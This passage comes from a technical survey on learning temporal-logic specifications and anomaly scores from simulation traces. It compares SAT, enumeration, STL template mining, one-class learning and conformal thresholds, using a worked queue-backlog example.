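Noise made the SAT method's formulas much larger, while those from MaxSAT stayed about the same size. But MaxSAT ran out of time on more than half of the noisy sets.

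Tolerating errors is risky when failures are rare. With 99 nominal traces and one faulty one, the formula "true", which every trace satisfies, has a loss of only 0.01. A program with κ = 0.05 would accept it and miss the failure. In a variant of their method that builds decision trees, Gaglione and colleagues solved this problem by giving each class half of the total weight, which raises the loss of "true" to 0.5.

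Sometimes a trace is labelled correctly but recorded wrongly, for example because a sensor dropped a reading. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each trace with a group of candidates that differ from it in at most k event values. The formula must correctly classify at least one candidate from each group, except in a tolerated fraction of groups. In the paper's tests, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier SAT-based methods did.

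The groups grow quickly with k. A trace with 100 steps and five events has 501 candidates for k = 1 and 125,251 for k = 2. The allowance also makes a failure that shows up in only one event value look the same as a recording error.

### Enumerating formulas

A program can also build every formula in order of size and test each one, without using a solver. Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published a fast version for graphics processors in 2024. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues explain how it works in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025). The program stores whether a formula is true at each step of a trace as a string of bits. On trace A, the string for "falls" is 000111. The string for X falls is that string shifted left, 001110, and the string for F falls is 111111. If two formulas have the same bits on every trace, the program keeps only one.

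Even so, the number of formulas grows too fast to search much beyond size 8. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarlet, a program that searches a smaller set. Scarlet builds "directed" formulas, which describe events in a fixed order, and then joins them with "and" and "or".

Raha and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should visit an office and then a container without entering a wet area. One faulty trace has the visits in the wrong order, and two others pass through the wet area. The directed formula F(office ∧ F X container) rules out the first, and G ¬wet, from a mirror-image set of formulas, rules out the other two. Joined with "and", the two formulas separate the nominal traces from the faulty ones. Their tool, Scarlet, can return a formula early and keep improving it while it runs, but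 it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one and leaves out the "until" operator.

Bathie and colleagues report that Scarlet is unreliable for formulas above size 15. Their own program, Bolt, enumerates all formulas up to a fixed size, then combines them using only "and" and "or". For this second step, it needs just one bit per trace for each formula, to record whether the whole trace satisfies the formula. On a collection of more than 15,000 tasks, Bolt was over 100 times faster than earlier programs on 70% of them, and its formulas were at least as small in 98% of cases.

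### What makes the search hard

Finding the smallest formula is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Fijalkow and Lagarde that this holds even for formulas whose only operators are "next" and "and". The difficulty comes from requiring the smallest formula, since a program can quickly list the differences between traces.

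Longer traces mainly make each candidate take more computation to check. In the SAT method, each subformula needs a variable for every step of every trace. With 1,000 traces of 200 steps, a formula of size 10 needs two million variables. Neider and Gavran note that modern solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. In enumeration, longer traces need more memory. Fewer formulas also agree at every step, so the program discards fewer duplicates.

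Adding events increases the number of candidate formulas. Raha and colleagues give an expression for the number of LTL formulas of each size that don't use "until". It implies that, for a single event, the number grows by a factor of about seven with each step up in size. The same calculation for m events gives a factor of 3 + 4√m, which is 11 for four events and 23 for twenty-five. Logging every available event just in case therefore makes the search much harder.

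Kouteili and colleagues found that the complexity of the formula and the number of traces affected the running time more than trace length did. But they tested only traces of four to eight steps, which is very short for a simulation.

A neural network can predict a formula without a search. İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis (2024), in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic*, trained the kinds of networks used in language models on random formulas, each paired with a trace that satisfies it. Given a new trace, the network writes a formula one symbol at a time. It produced correct formulas with a fraction of the computation of a combinatorial search. Because the network is given only one trace and no faulty ones, the formula "true" would always count as correct, so İsık and colleagues also measured how specific each formula was.

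Neider and Roy list two other neural methods that learn from both classes, but neither guarantees a formula that fits. A program can quickly check a proposed formula against the labelled traces, though, so a wrong one wastes little time. General-purpose language models can also propose specifications, as Oca does for Java code. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, point out that such models can translate written requirements into formulas, but only if clear documentation exists.

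### Learning thresholds and delays as well

For STL, the program has to find thresholds and time intervals as well as the formula's structure. Kong, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*, start with the simplest formulas, which require one signal to be above or below a threshold, either throughout an interval or at least once in it. With four signals, this gives 16 templates. The program fits each template's threshold and interval by simulated annealing, a randomised optimisation method. If no template separates the traces well enough, the program drops the worst ones and combines the others in pairs with "and" or "or".

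The templates form a graph, ordered by how much they permit. One template lies below a second if, for the same parameter values, every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Moving up the graph never lowers a trace's robustness, so the program can search upward for a more permissive formula. It also penalises length, so that the formula doesn't become as complicated as the data.

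Kong and colleagues tested the method on 600 simulated tracks of cattle, some of which had wandered through a broken fence onto a neighbour's land. The program first looked at the second half of each track and found that a single condition identified the strays: the y coordinate stayed below 47.56 metres for about three minutes. It then searched for an early warning and found one that combined x ≥ 25 with y < 58.99. These bounds are close to the corner of the area around the gap, at x = 25 and y = 60, so the formula showed where the fence was broken.

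The two searches took 305.5 and 643.1 seconds. On 600 simulated runs of a gene network, they took 494.0 and 693.7 seconds. The cattle formulas made no errors, but Kong and colleagues tested them on the same tracks the program had learned from.

Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016), in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, tested their formulas on held-out traces. Their program builds a decision tree in which each node tests a trace against a short STL formula and sends it left or right depending on the result. At each node, the program picks the test that best separates nominal from faulty traces, then does the same for the two resulting groups. It never reconsiders earlier choices, because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete.

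A tree translates directly into a formula. If a node's test is φ and the formulas for its two branches are L and R, the formula for the node is (φ ∧ L) ∨ (¬φ ∧ R).

Bombara and colleagues used two sets of simulated data. One had 2,000 tracks of ships near a harbour, half of them suspicious, such as ships that first turned towards an island. The other had 1,200 runs of a car's fuel control system, half of them with faults in one or both of two sensors. They tried simple tests with one temporal operator and nested tests with two:

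| Data | Tests at the nodes | Error on held-out traces | Time per training round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | simple | 0.4% | about 16 minutes |
| Ships | nested | 0.7% | about 4 hours |
| Fuel control | simple | 3.5% | about 18 minutes |
| Fuel control | nested | 5.4% | about 15 hours |

The version with nested tests was slower and no more accurate than the simple version. The two versions also used different optimisers, selection criteria and stopping rules, so nesting alone may not explain the result. On the ship data, the simple version took about as long to run as an earlier method and had about a twentieth of its error rate.

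These error rates are low, but a search program runs many simulations. If the 0.4% rate held over 100,000 runs, about 400 verdicts would be wrong. The held-out traces contained the same kinds of fault as the training traces, so the results don't measure accuracy on new kinds.

When a trace consists of events with time stamps, a failure may show up only in the delays between events. Ho and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that starts and finishes two jobs in the same order in a nominal trace and a faulty one. The first job takes 3.5 time units in the nominal trace, but in the faulty trace it takes 12.5 and misses its deadline. No LTL formula can distinguish these traces, because LTL ignores the delays.

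Their program looks for pairs of traces like this and finds a whole number between the two delays. It then adds a new event to the traces, such as "finishes within 4 time units", and passes them to an ordinary LTL learner such as Bolt. Ho and colleagues prove that their method can find a separating formula whenever a timed automaton, a standard model of systems with clocks, could separate the traces. In the worst case, each additional event doubles the computation required.

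### What the labels leave open

In the scheduler example, any whole number from 4 to 12 would separate the two traces, and the true deadline could be any of them. In the cattle example, the neighbour's land ended at y = 45 and the right pasture began at y = 60, so the learned threshold of 47.56 was also one of many that would have worked.

The queue labels likewise allow any π from 8 up to but not including 18 in G(q ≤ π). A program designed to find the tightest formula would choose 8, while one designed to keep the threshold as far as possible from both classes would choose 13, halfway between the two peaks. Bombara and colleagues argue that a wide margin helps a formula classify new traces correctly. But we can't tell from the labelled traces whether a backlog of 12 already means trouble.

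The structure of the formula is open too. F falls and G ¬(over ten) both separate the four labelled traces, but they disagree about others:

| Trace | Backlog q at times 0 to 5 | F falls | G ¬(over ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 2, 5, 9, 12, 15, 18 | violated | violated |
| Frozen | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | violated | satisfied |
| Quiet | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Overload after a dip | 4, 2, 9, 12, 15, 18 | satisfied | violated |

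The program returns F falls because it is the smaller formula. It happens to flag the deadlock and not the quiet day, but it misses an overload if the backlog dips even once. If the engineer had logged only "over ten", the program would have returned G ¬(over ten), which flags that overload but misses the deadlock.

More labelled failures can settle some of these questions. In *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026), Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues learn rules for FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. Their program uses the recorded numbers to work out how each variable changes, such as a coordinate going up or down by one, so nobody has to define events by hand. It then adds comparisons between variables, such as whether the player and a hole are in the same place, and passes the result to an extended version of Bolt.

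From two successful and two failed runs, the program correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also learned that the player must never move up, which fitted the four runs by coincidence. A controller built to obey these rules moved the player down into a hole. With this run added as a faulty trace, the program learned that the player must avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller moved the player into the third. After one more faulty trace, the rule covered all three.

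With 12 successful and 12 failed runs, the learned rules won on all 50 test boards, including boards of other sizes. But more traces don't help if they all share the same coincidence. In CliffWalking, a similar game, rules learned from a single board won on only 17 of 50 test boards, whether they were learned from 4 or 20 runs of each kind. When the runs came from varied boards, 4 of each kind were enough to win on all 50.

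Preferring small formulas can lead to a useless answer. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* gives the example of a developer who hopes to find G(a → F b), "every a leads to a b", but instead gets a ∨ ¬b, which concerns only the first step. This formula is smaller and fits the data, but it does not describe how the system responds to events.

Kouteili and colleagues avoid this by fixing the temporal structure in advance. They learn formulas in a fragment of LTL called GR(1), which have the form "assumptions → guarantees". The assumptions concern the environment and the guarantees concern the system. Each side can contain conditions on the first step, conditions that always hold, and conditions that keep recurring. For the queue, such a formula might be

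G F (worker available) → G F (queue empty),

meaning that if workers keep becoming available, the queue keeps emptying. A falsifier could not violate this simply by removing all the workers, because the assumption would then be false.

The program, GR1MINE, uses Neider and Gavran's encoding only for the conditions inside this structure. Kouteili and colleagues tested it on 120 specifications. For each, they generated 20 nominal and 20 faulty traces of six steps and set a limit of three minutes. They compared it with ATLAS, a general LTL learner that can also accept restrictions on the form of the answer:

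| Program | Solved, GR(1) specifications (of 60) | Solved, other specifications (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 | 38 |
| ATLAS, any LTL formula | 33 | 18 |
| ATLAS, restricted to a simple GR(1) form | 22 | 1 |

No controller could satisfy 12 of the 51 formulas that the unrestricted version of ATLAS found. One of them required the system to make another device send a request. The other 39 were trivial formulas, such as "this event eventually happens". A controller could satisfy every formula from GR1MINE, but Kouteili and colleagues did not report how many matched the specification behind the traces.

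GR1MINE also needs traces that end in a loop repeating forever, because "keeps recurring" has little meaning on a finite trace. A simulation that stops at a time limit doesn't provide such a loop, so a tester would have to decide how the run would have continued.

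## Learning a formula from nominal traces alone

A program that learns from labelled traces needs examples of failure, and engineers often have none. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that collecting them from medical devices or self-driving cars could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Simulating failures avoids this harm, but a person still has to recognise a failure to label it, and can't label a kind that nobody has thought of. Nominal traces are usually easier to get, so some programs learn from them alone, as do many neural anomaly detectors.

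Learning a formula from nominal traces alone is an ill-posed problem. With no faulty traces to reject, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which every trace satisfies. At the other extreme, a very long formula could list the given traces and reject everything else. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold, which implies that positive examples alone cannot in general identify the exact formula behind them. Each method therefore has to add its own preference for some formulas over others.

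### The strongest formula of a limited size

Roy and colleagues let the user set a maximum size n. Their program then looks for an LTL formula φ that meets three conditions:

- Every nominal trace satisfies φ.
- φ has at most n distinct subformulas.
- No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly stronger than φ, meaning that it implies φ but φ does not imply it.

The size limit prevents the program from listing the traces, and the third condition rules out "true" whenever something more informative fits. The program starts with "true" as its best formula φ. In each round, a solver proposes another formula φ′ that fits the nominal traces and rejects every trace on a list of counterexamples, which is empty at first. The program then compares the two formulas:

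1. If φ′ is equivalent to φ, it discards φ′.
2. If φ′ is strictly stronger, it makes φ′ the new best formula and adds to the list a trace that φ allows and φ′ rejects.
3. Otherwise, it keeps φ and adds a trace that φ′ allows and φ rejects, so that the solver cannot propose φ′ again.

The loop ends when the solver finds nothing more to propose. The program generates the counterexamples, which are not known failures, and rejects them only because a stronger formula can exclude them and still fit the nominal traces.

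In the queue example, when the size limit n is 2, the program can return F falls, as it did with labelled traces. When n is 3, it can return the stronger formula F G falls, which on a finite trace means that the backlog is falling at the last reading. Both formulas reject the runaway and frozen traces. But the quiet trace, which is harmless, satisfies the first formula and violates the second, because its backlog drops from 1 to 0 and then stays there. Raising the size limit by one can therefore cause a false alarm, even though the nominal traces are the same.

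Roy and colleagues tested their method on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 nominal traces of ten steps for each. The program returned a formula at least as strong as the original pattern in three cases. A faster version, in which the solver does part of the comparison, did so in five cases. In the other cases, the learned formula allowed some traces that the original forbids. The faster version no longer guarantees a strongest formula, because it compares formulas only on traces of up to eight steps.

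The programs learned from 10,000 traces of a simulated drone, sorted into three groups, that the drone "either always glides or never glides", and that its sideways tilt changes whenever its nose changes direction. A drone that cut its engine halfway through a flight would violate the first rule, but the traces contain no information about whether that would be a fault.

Other methods use other preferences. Roy and colleagues mention one by Kasenberg and Scheutz that looks for formulas separating the nominal traces from random runs of the system. A simulator could supply these runs. Neider and Roy describe one by Chou and colleagues that uses application-specific cost functions to find a formula that describes the examples tightly.

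### Rewarding a tight fit

For STL templates, the counterpart of "true" is a threshold so loose that no trace could violate it. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, recommend parameter values on the boundary between satisfaction and violation. These are the tight values that binary search finds for monotonic templates. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, wanted a score that gradient-based optimisers could use to find these values. Robustness is unsuitable because it favours loose thresholds. Its absolute value is lowest at the boundary but is not differentiable there, and a small error can leave the optimiser on the wrong side, with a formula that some trace violates.

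For a single inequality with robustness r, their score is

P(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

where β, at least 1, sets how sharp the peak is. The score is negative when the reading violates the inequality, peaks when the reading only just satisfies it, and then declines. With β = 10 and a backlog of 8, the inequality q ≤ π scores −2.7 for π = 7, 2.2 for π = 8.25, 0.6 for π = 9 and 0.1 for π = 18. "Always" takes the lowest score in its time interval and adds a factor that favours long intervals. "Eventually" takes the highest and adds a factor that favours short ones. The program picks the parameters that give the worst-scoring trace the best score.

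This definition works poorly for "eventually". In F(q ≥ π), any reading just above π gives the peak score, even if the backlog later goes much higher. A, B and C all contain readings of 3 and 4, so π = 2.75 and π = 3.75 both score 2.2, while π = 5.75, which is close to the tight value of 6, scores only 0.5. With π = 2.75, the frozen trace would pass.

The smooth score makes the search faster. On a test signal, gradient-based optimisation was 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free method. It also handled a template with 24 parameters, while the gradient-free method failed to finish within an hour on templates with more than 18.

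In another test, two simulated agents guarded a 10 × 10 grid with at most two intruders at a time, and each agent moved towards the nearest intruder. From 1,000 time steps, the program learned that the agents neutralised every intruder within 39.001 steps and always stayed at least 4.998 units apart. Nobody had programmed the agents to keep their distance, and Jha and colleagues attribute the separation to the movement rule and the limit of two intruders.

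They also used 221 seconds of data from a real car and learned that its speed stayed at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle was large. They suggest enforcing such rules on self-driving cars, but a limit learned from one short drive mostly reflects how that person drove on that road. People wrote the formula templates for these tests. A later version of *TeLEx* also learns the formula's structure by building complex formulas from simpler ones.

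### Leaving some traces outside the formula

Both methods require every given trace to satisfy the formula. Jones, Kong and Belta, in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, dropped this requirement in 2014. Their program receives unlabelled traces, a few of which may come from a system under attack. They assume that attacks are rare and that attacked runs look qualitatively different from normal ones. The program searches a graph of STL templates, like the one for labelled traces in the cattle example, and minimises

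d(φ) + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ μᵢ − ε, with μᵢ = max(0, ε/2 − ρᵢ).

N is the number of traces and ρᵢ is the robustness of trace i. The other symbols have these roles:

- d(φ) penalises loose thresholds. It also penalises conditions that start late, because Jones and colleagues wanted early warnings.
- ε is the gap between traces that count as normal and traces that count as anomalous. Subtracting it rewards a wide gap.
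- μᵢ is the amount by which trace i falls short of the required margin, ε/2.
- ν is the largest share of attacked traces that the user expects. A small ν makes it expensive to leave traces outside the formula.

The main test was a simulated train with three cars, each with its own brake. The brakes engage, after random delays, when the speed passes 28.5 metres per second, and release when it falls below 20. Of 50 traces, 43 were normal, and in the other seven an attacker had disabled all three brakes. The program learned the formula

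F_[0,100)(F_[10,69)(v < 24.9) ∧ F_[13.9,44.2)(v > 17.66)).

The formula means that there is a moment in the first 100 seconds after which the speed v drops below 24.9 at some point 10 to 69 seconds later and exceeds 17.66 at some point 13.9 to 44.2 seconds later. It separated all 50 traces correctly, after 154 seconds of computation. But these were the traces the program had learned from, and they included no attacks on only one or two brakes.

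The formula is also weaker than its perfect score suggests. Only the first condition detects the attack, because a train without brakes easily exceeds 17.66 and so satisfies the second. A single slowdown satisfies the first condition, so a train whose brakes worked once and then failed could pass. A train that stood safely at a platform for the whole run would violate the second condition.

Kong, Jones and Belta, in *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*, report the train test again, along with a test on simulated ships approaching a harbour. The ship test used labels. Half the ships sailed normally to port, a quarter turned off towards an island as if to pick up trafficked people, and a quarter approached a ferry and hurried back to sea. From 100 traces, the program learned

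F_[0,320)(G_[28,227)(y > 21.73) ∧ G_[308,313)(x < 34.51)),

with times in minutes and coordinates in tens of metres. The first condition keeps the ship's y coordinate above a line near the edge of the channel for more than three hours, and the second requires it to be close to port about five hours after the starting moment. An online version, which updated its formulas as labelled traces arrived, learned a similar formula from 2,000 traces.

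| Test | Labels given | Training traces | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting signal | no | 96 normal, 4 attacked | 1% on 100 other traces |
| Train | no | 43 normal, 7 attacked | 0% on the same traces |
| Ships | yes | 50 normal, 50 suspicious | 9.5% |
| Ships, online version | yes | 1,000 normal, 1,000 suspicious | 8.85% on the same traces |

The drifting signal, a simple artificial system from the 2014 paper, is the only case where the program learned without labels and was tested on held-out traces. Its error rate was 1% because it missed one attack in 100 test traces, but only seven of those traces were attacks. The ship results cannot show whether labels help, because the task was different.

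In *One-Shot Learning of Ensembles of Temporal Logic Formulas for Anomaly Detection*, Indri, Bartoli and colleagues (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to learn a set of STL formulas that tightly describe normal behaviour. They report that the formulas detected anomalies well on two real-world datasets.

### Faulty runs among the nominal traces

People rarely check thousands of simulation runs one by one before accepting them as nominal, so some may contain failures. If a method requires every trace to satisfy the formula, one failed run can spoil the result. For example, the runaway trace would raise the tight limit in G(q ≤ π) from 8 to 18, as it did in the refitting loop, and adding a thousand clean traces would not lower it.

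A deadlock hidden among the training traces causes a different problem, because it loosens the bound. The tight lower bound on the peak of A, B and C gives F(q ≥ 6), because A peaks at 6. If the training set also includes the frozen trace, the bound drops to 3. The deadlock then satisfies the formula and raises no alarm, while the quiet day still violates it by 2 and raises a false alarm.

Contamination can also change a formula's structure. With the runaway trace in the set, F falls no longer fits, but F(falls ∨ over ten) does. This formula requires the backlog to fall or exceed ten at some point, so an overload satisfies it even if the queue never drains.

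The method of Fahim and colleagues for uncertain readings does not solve this, since a hidden failure may be recorded perfectly. Allowing the formula to misclassify a small share of traces, as the MaxSAT method does, is not enough either, because if every trace is labeled "nominal", the formula "true" misclassifies none of them. The program also needs an objective that favors tight formulas, such as the one Jones and colleagues use.

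To see how it works, take the four traces A, B, C and runaway with the template G(q ≤ π). For simplicity, set the gap ε to zero and let the tightness penalty d be π itself. Raising the limit by one job then costs 1 and saves 1/(4ν) for each trace that still exceeds it:

| ν | Saving per trace | Learned limit π | Traces left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 18 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 8 | runaway |
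| 0.6 | 0.42 | 7 | runaway and C |

With ν = 0.1, the program accepts the failing run as normal, and with ν = 0.6, it rejects a normal run. The user has to guess roughly how many traces are faulty before knowing which ones they are. Even with a good guess, the program cannot distinguish a rare failure from a rare harmless day. If the fourth trace is quiet instead of runaway, the same calculation for F(q ≥ π) with ν = 0.3 gives π = 6 and excludes the quiet trace. If most runs deadlock, the assumption that faults are rare is false, and the program will learn the deadlock as normal behaviour.

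### Violations that do no harm

Some problems would remain even with clean data. The next table shows the results for four templates fitted as tightly as possible to A, B and C alone. Each number is the robustness of a test trace, and a negative number means a violation.

| Tight rule from A, B and C | Runaway | Frozen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backlog never exceeds 8: G(q ≤ 8) | −10 | +5 | +7 |
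| The backlog reaches 6 at some point: F(q ≥ 6) | +12 | −3 | −5 |
| The backlog drops by at least 2 between two readings | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| The first reading is 1 or 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The deadlock violates the mined lower bound F(q ≥ 6), but the quiet day violates it more, as with the hand-written F(q ≥ 4). The order is reversed for the rule about drops, and the two traces violate the rule about the first reading equally. The size of a violation depends on which feature the template measures, so an engineer cannot use it to judge how serious the event is.

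A formula mined from nominal traces describes what was usual in them, so the judgement of whether a departure from it is harmful has to come from elsewhere. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, get it from a teacher. Their program keeps a list of candidate formulas and generates traces that satisfy some candidates but not others. The teacher labels these traces and answers questions in ordinary language about the intended behaviour. When the program compared all the rival candidates in tests with 36 target formulas, it found every target, starting from ten traces and using fewer than seven queries on average.

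The teacher in these tests was simulated. A real engineer would need to see more than the backlog to label the frozen trace.

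## Learning an anomaly score and setting its threshold

An anomaly score compares a whole trace with the nominal ones, whereas a mined formula checks particular features, such as the trace's peak or its largest drop. Scoring doesn't require a template, but someone still has to decide which measurements to compare, how to compare them, and how high a score counts as a suspected failure.

Many detectors use one-class learning, training only on nominal traces. They find statistical outliers, which their users hope are the failures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) calls this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption.

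### Distances, boundaries and random cuts

The simplest score is the squared distance to the mean nominal trace. If x_t is the backlog at time t and m_t is the mean backlog of the nominal traces at that time, the score is

s(x) = Σ_t (x_t − m_t)².

In the queue example, the mean of A, B and C is (1.67, 4, 7, 6, 3.67, 2.33). The nominal traces score at most 3.7, the frozen trace (the deadlock) scores 28.7, the quiet trace 111.7 and the runaway trace 415. A threshold of 10 would catch the deadlock, which the hand-written rule G(q ≤ 10) missed. But any threshold that catches the deadlock also flags the harmless quiet day, because the quiet day scores higher.

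This score compares each reading with the average reading at the same time, so healthy runs that are merely late get high scores. If trace A were one reading later (1, 2, 4, 6, 5, 3), its score would be 15.7, more than four times the highest nominal score. If half of the nominal days peaked early and half late, their mean would be a plateau unlike any of them.

Measuring the distance to the nearest nominal trace avoids the plateau because every nominal trace serves as a reference. But as with mined formulas, an unnoticed deadlock in the training set makes later deadlocks look normal. Emmott and colleagues describe a related problem called masking, in which many similar anomalies form a dense cluster and stop looking like outliers.

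A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the nominal traces. It maps each trace x to a vector φ(x) and finds a direction w and an offset r that minimise

½‖w‖² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − r, with w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ r − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

N is the number of traces, ξᵢ is the amount by which trace i falls outside the boundary, and ν is an upper limit on the share of training traces left outside. Jones and colleagues learn STL formulas with an objective of much the same form. The anomaly score is r − w·φ(x), which is positive outside the boundary. With the usual choice of φ, w·φ(x) is a weighted sum of x's similarities to the training traces, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), so the normal region can have several separate parts, such as one for early peaks and one for late ones.

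These similarities approach zero as distance grows, so the score levels off. With γ = 0.1, the highest similarity to a nominal trace is 0.20 for the frozen trace, 0.0002 for the quiet trace and nearly zero for the runaway trace. The machine therefore gives the quiet and runaway traces almost the same score.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random. Each tree repeatedly picks one reading and a random value within its range, and splits the traces there until each is alone. Unusual traces tend to need fewer cuts. If E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts for trace x, and c(n) is the average for a random tree built from n traces, the score is

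s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)).

For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2, so a trace isolated by four cuts scores 0.76 and one that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5. The method suits unlabelled data that already contain some failures. If all the training traces are nominal, every cut lies within the nominal range, and a final backlog of 18 falls in the same branch as a final backlog of 4.

All of these scores ignore the order of the readings, so swapping the readings at times 1 and 4 in every trace would leave the distances unchanged. Park and Kang (2026) note in *PaAno* that most classical detectors were originally meant for separate data points rather than time series. Such a detector cannot detect the deadlock from one reading at a time, because a backlog of 3 occurs in A, B and C. The usual remedy is to score windows of several consecutive readings.

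### Reconstruction and prediction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input x into a few numbers z = f(x), then rebuilds an approximation of the input, x′ = g(z). When trained on nominal traces, it learns to rebuild them well. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x′‖², so any input the network can rebuild accurately counts as normal.

A tiny version for the queue could compress each trace into a single number, z, and rebuild it as z times the mean nominal trace, choosing the z that fits best. A prediction score works differently. It forecasts each reading from earlier ones and adds up the squared errors. Fitting a straight line to A, B and C gives the forecast "next backlog = 3.19 + 0.31 × current backlog". The table compares the scores and adds a day with exactly three times the average load:

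| Trace | Distance to mean | Reconstruction error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| C | 3.7 | 0.3 | 17.6 |
| Frozen | 28.7 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Quiet | 111.7 | 0.7 | 47.7 |
| Runaway | 415.0 | 271.5 | 221.1 |
| Triple load (5, 12, 21, 18, 11, 7) | 490.7 | 0.0 | 321.0 |

Like the formula F falls, the reconstruction error flags both failures and passes the quiet day, because z encodes the trace's size and the error depends only on its shape. For the same reason, it gives the triple load a perfect score, although the backlog reaches 21. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) recommends describing detectors by their invariances, the changes they ignore. The invariance is easy to see here, but with a large autoencoder it is hard to know in advance which faults the network will reconstruct as accurately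 as normal behaviour.

The deadlock gets a lower prediction-error score than any nominal trace, because a backlog that stays at 3 is easy to forecast. A model with a longer memory might learn that healthy backlogs never stay constant. Real recordings also contain this kind of fault. Wu and Keogh found NASA spacecraft signals that suddenly become constant, and they suggest a very simple check that flags any three equal readings in a row.

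Some sequence models predict a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the score is then the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y_t | past readings). For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y_t − μ)²/(2σ²).

An error of two jobs therefore counts for more where the model expects little variation. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proves that for stationary Gaussian processes, a broad family of random processes, this score reduces to the squared error of a linear regression on a fixed number of past readings. Such a regression detects spikes and sudden jumps well, but it can miss a slow drift because each reading is close to its forecast.

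Better measurements may matter more than a better formula for the score. Emmott and colleagues point out that without labels, users can define the task only by choosing the features. In the queue example, a record of finished jobs would distinguish the deadlock from the quiet day. Adding every available measurement is risky, though, because with more features, a healthy run is more likely to be unusual in at least one.

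### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the rate of false alarms stays below a chosen level α. The tester sets aside n nominal traces that the program did not train on, computes their scores and sorts them. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration traces and α = 5%, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

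This works because, if the 99 traces and a new nominal trace are exchangeable (every order of arrival is equally likely), the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed and whether or not they are any good. Even a detector that returned random numbers would have the same guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the detector finds.

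For α = 5%, the method also needs at least 19 calibration traces. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest of their scores. A, B and C would be too few even if they were not already used to compute the mean. The 5% rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 traces, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for simulation runs that differ only in their random seeds. Successive readings within a run are not exchangeable because each backlog depends on the one before, so the tester should calibrate on one score per trace. Exchangeability can also fail after a change to the software under test, or when a search program chooses the inputs.

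Li and colleagues built conformal prediction into the learning of STL formulas. Their score for a labelled trace depends on its robustness and a margin m. The score is 0 if the formula classifies the trace correctly by at least m, 1 if the robustness is within m of zero, and a larger number if the formula is wrong by more than m. Multiplying all robustness values by a constant changes nothing, but the problem of mixing miles per hour and revolutions per minute in a single formula remains.

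They tested the method on simulated robot arms, with 2,000 labelled trajectories for each of two tasks. When the arm had to put a block in a basket, training with the conformal score cut the error rate from 1.25% to 0.5%, or from about five mistakes to two on 400 test trajectories. When it had to deliver block A and then block B, the rate fell from 5.4% to 2.2%. For the second task, the program learned

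G_[24,38](112.10 < x₁ < 146.98 ∧ 63.74 < y₁ < 88.83),

which means that block A stays inside a box during most of the second half of the run. The formula does not mention block B. Li and colleagues regard it as a simplified but sufficient rule, and for classifying these trajectories it nearly is. As a definition of failure it would be a poor choice, since a robot that delivered block A and then stopped would pass.

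### What false alarms cost

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but failures in a mature system are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 simulation runs contain a failure. A detector with a recall of 90% finds nine of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 healthy runs, that adds about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of 109 alerts are real. The next table shows how this share, called the precision, depends on the false-alarm rate if recall stays at 90%:

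| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real failures found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

At ten minutes per alert, an engineer would need about 17 hours to check the 100 false alarms in the second row. The last row is hard to reach because a higher threshold usually lowers recall, and a conformal guarantee of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration traces.

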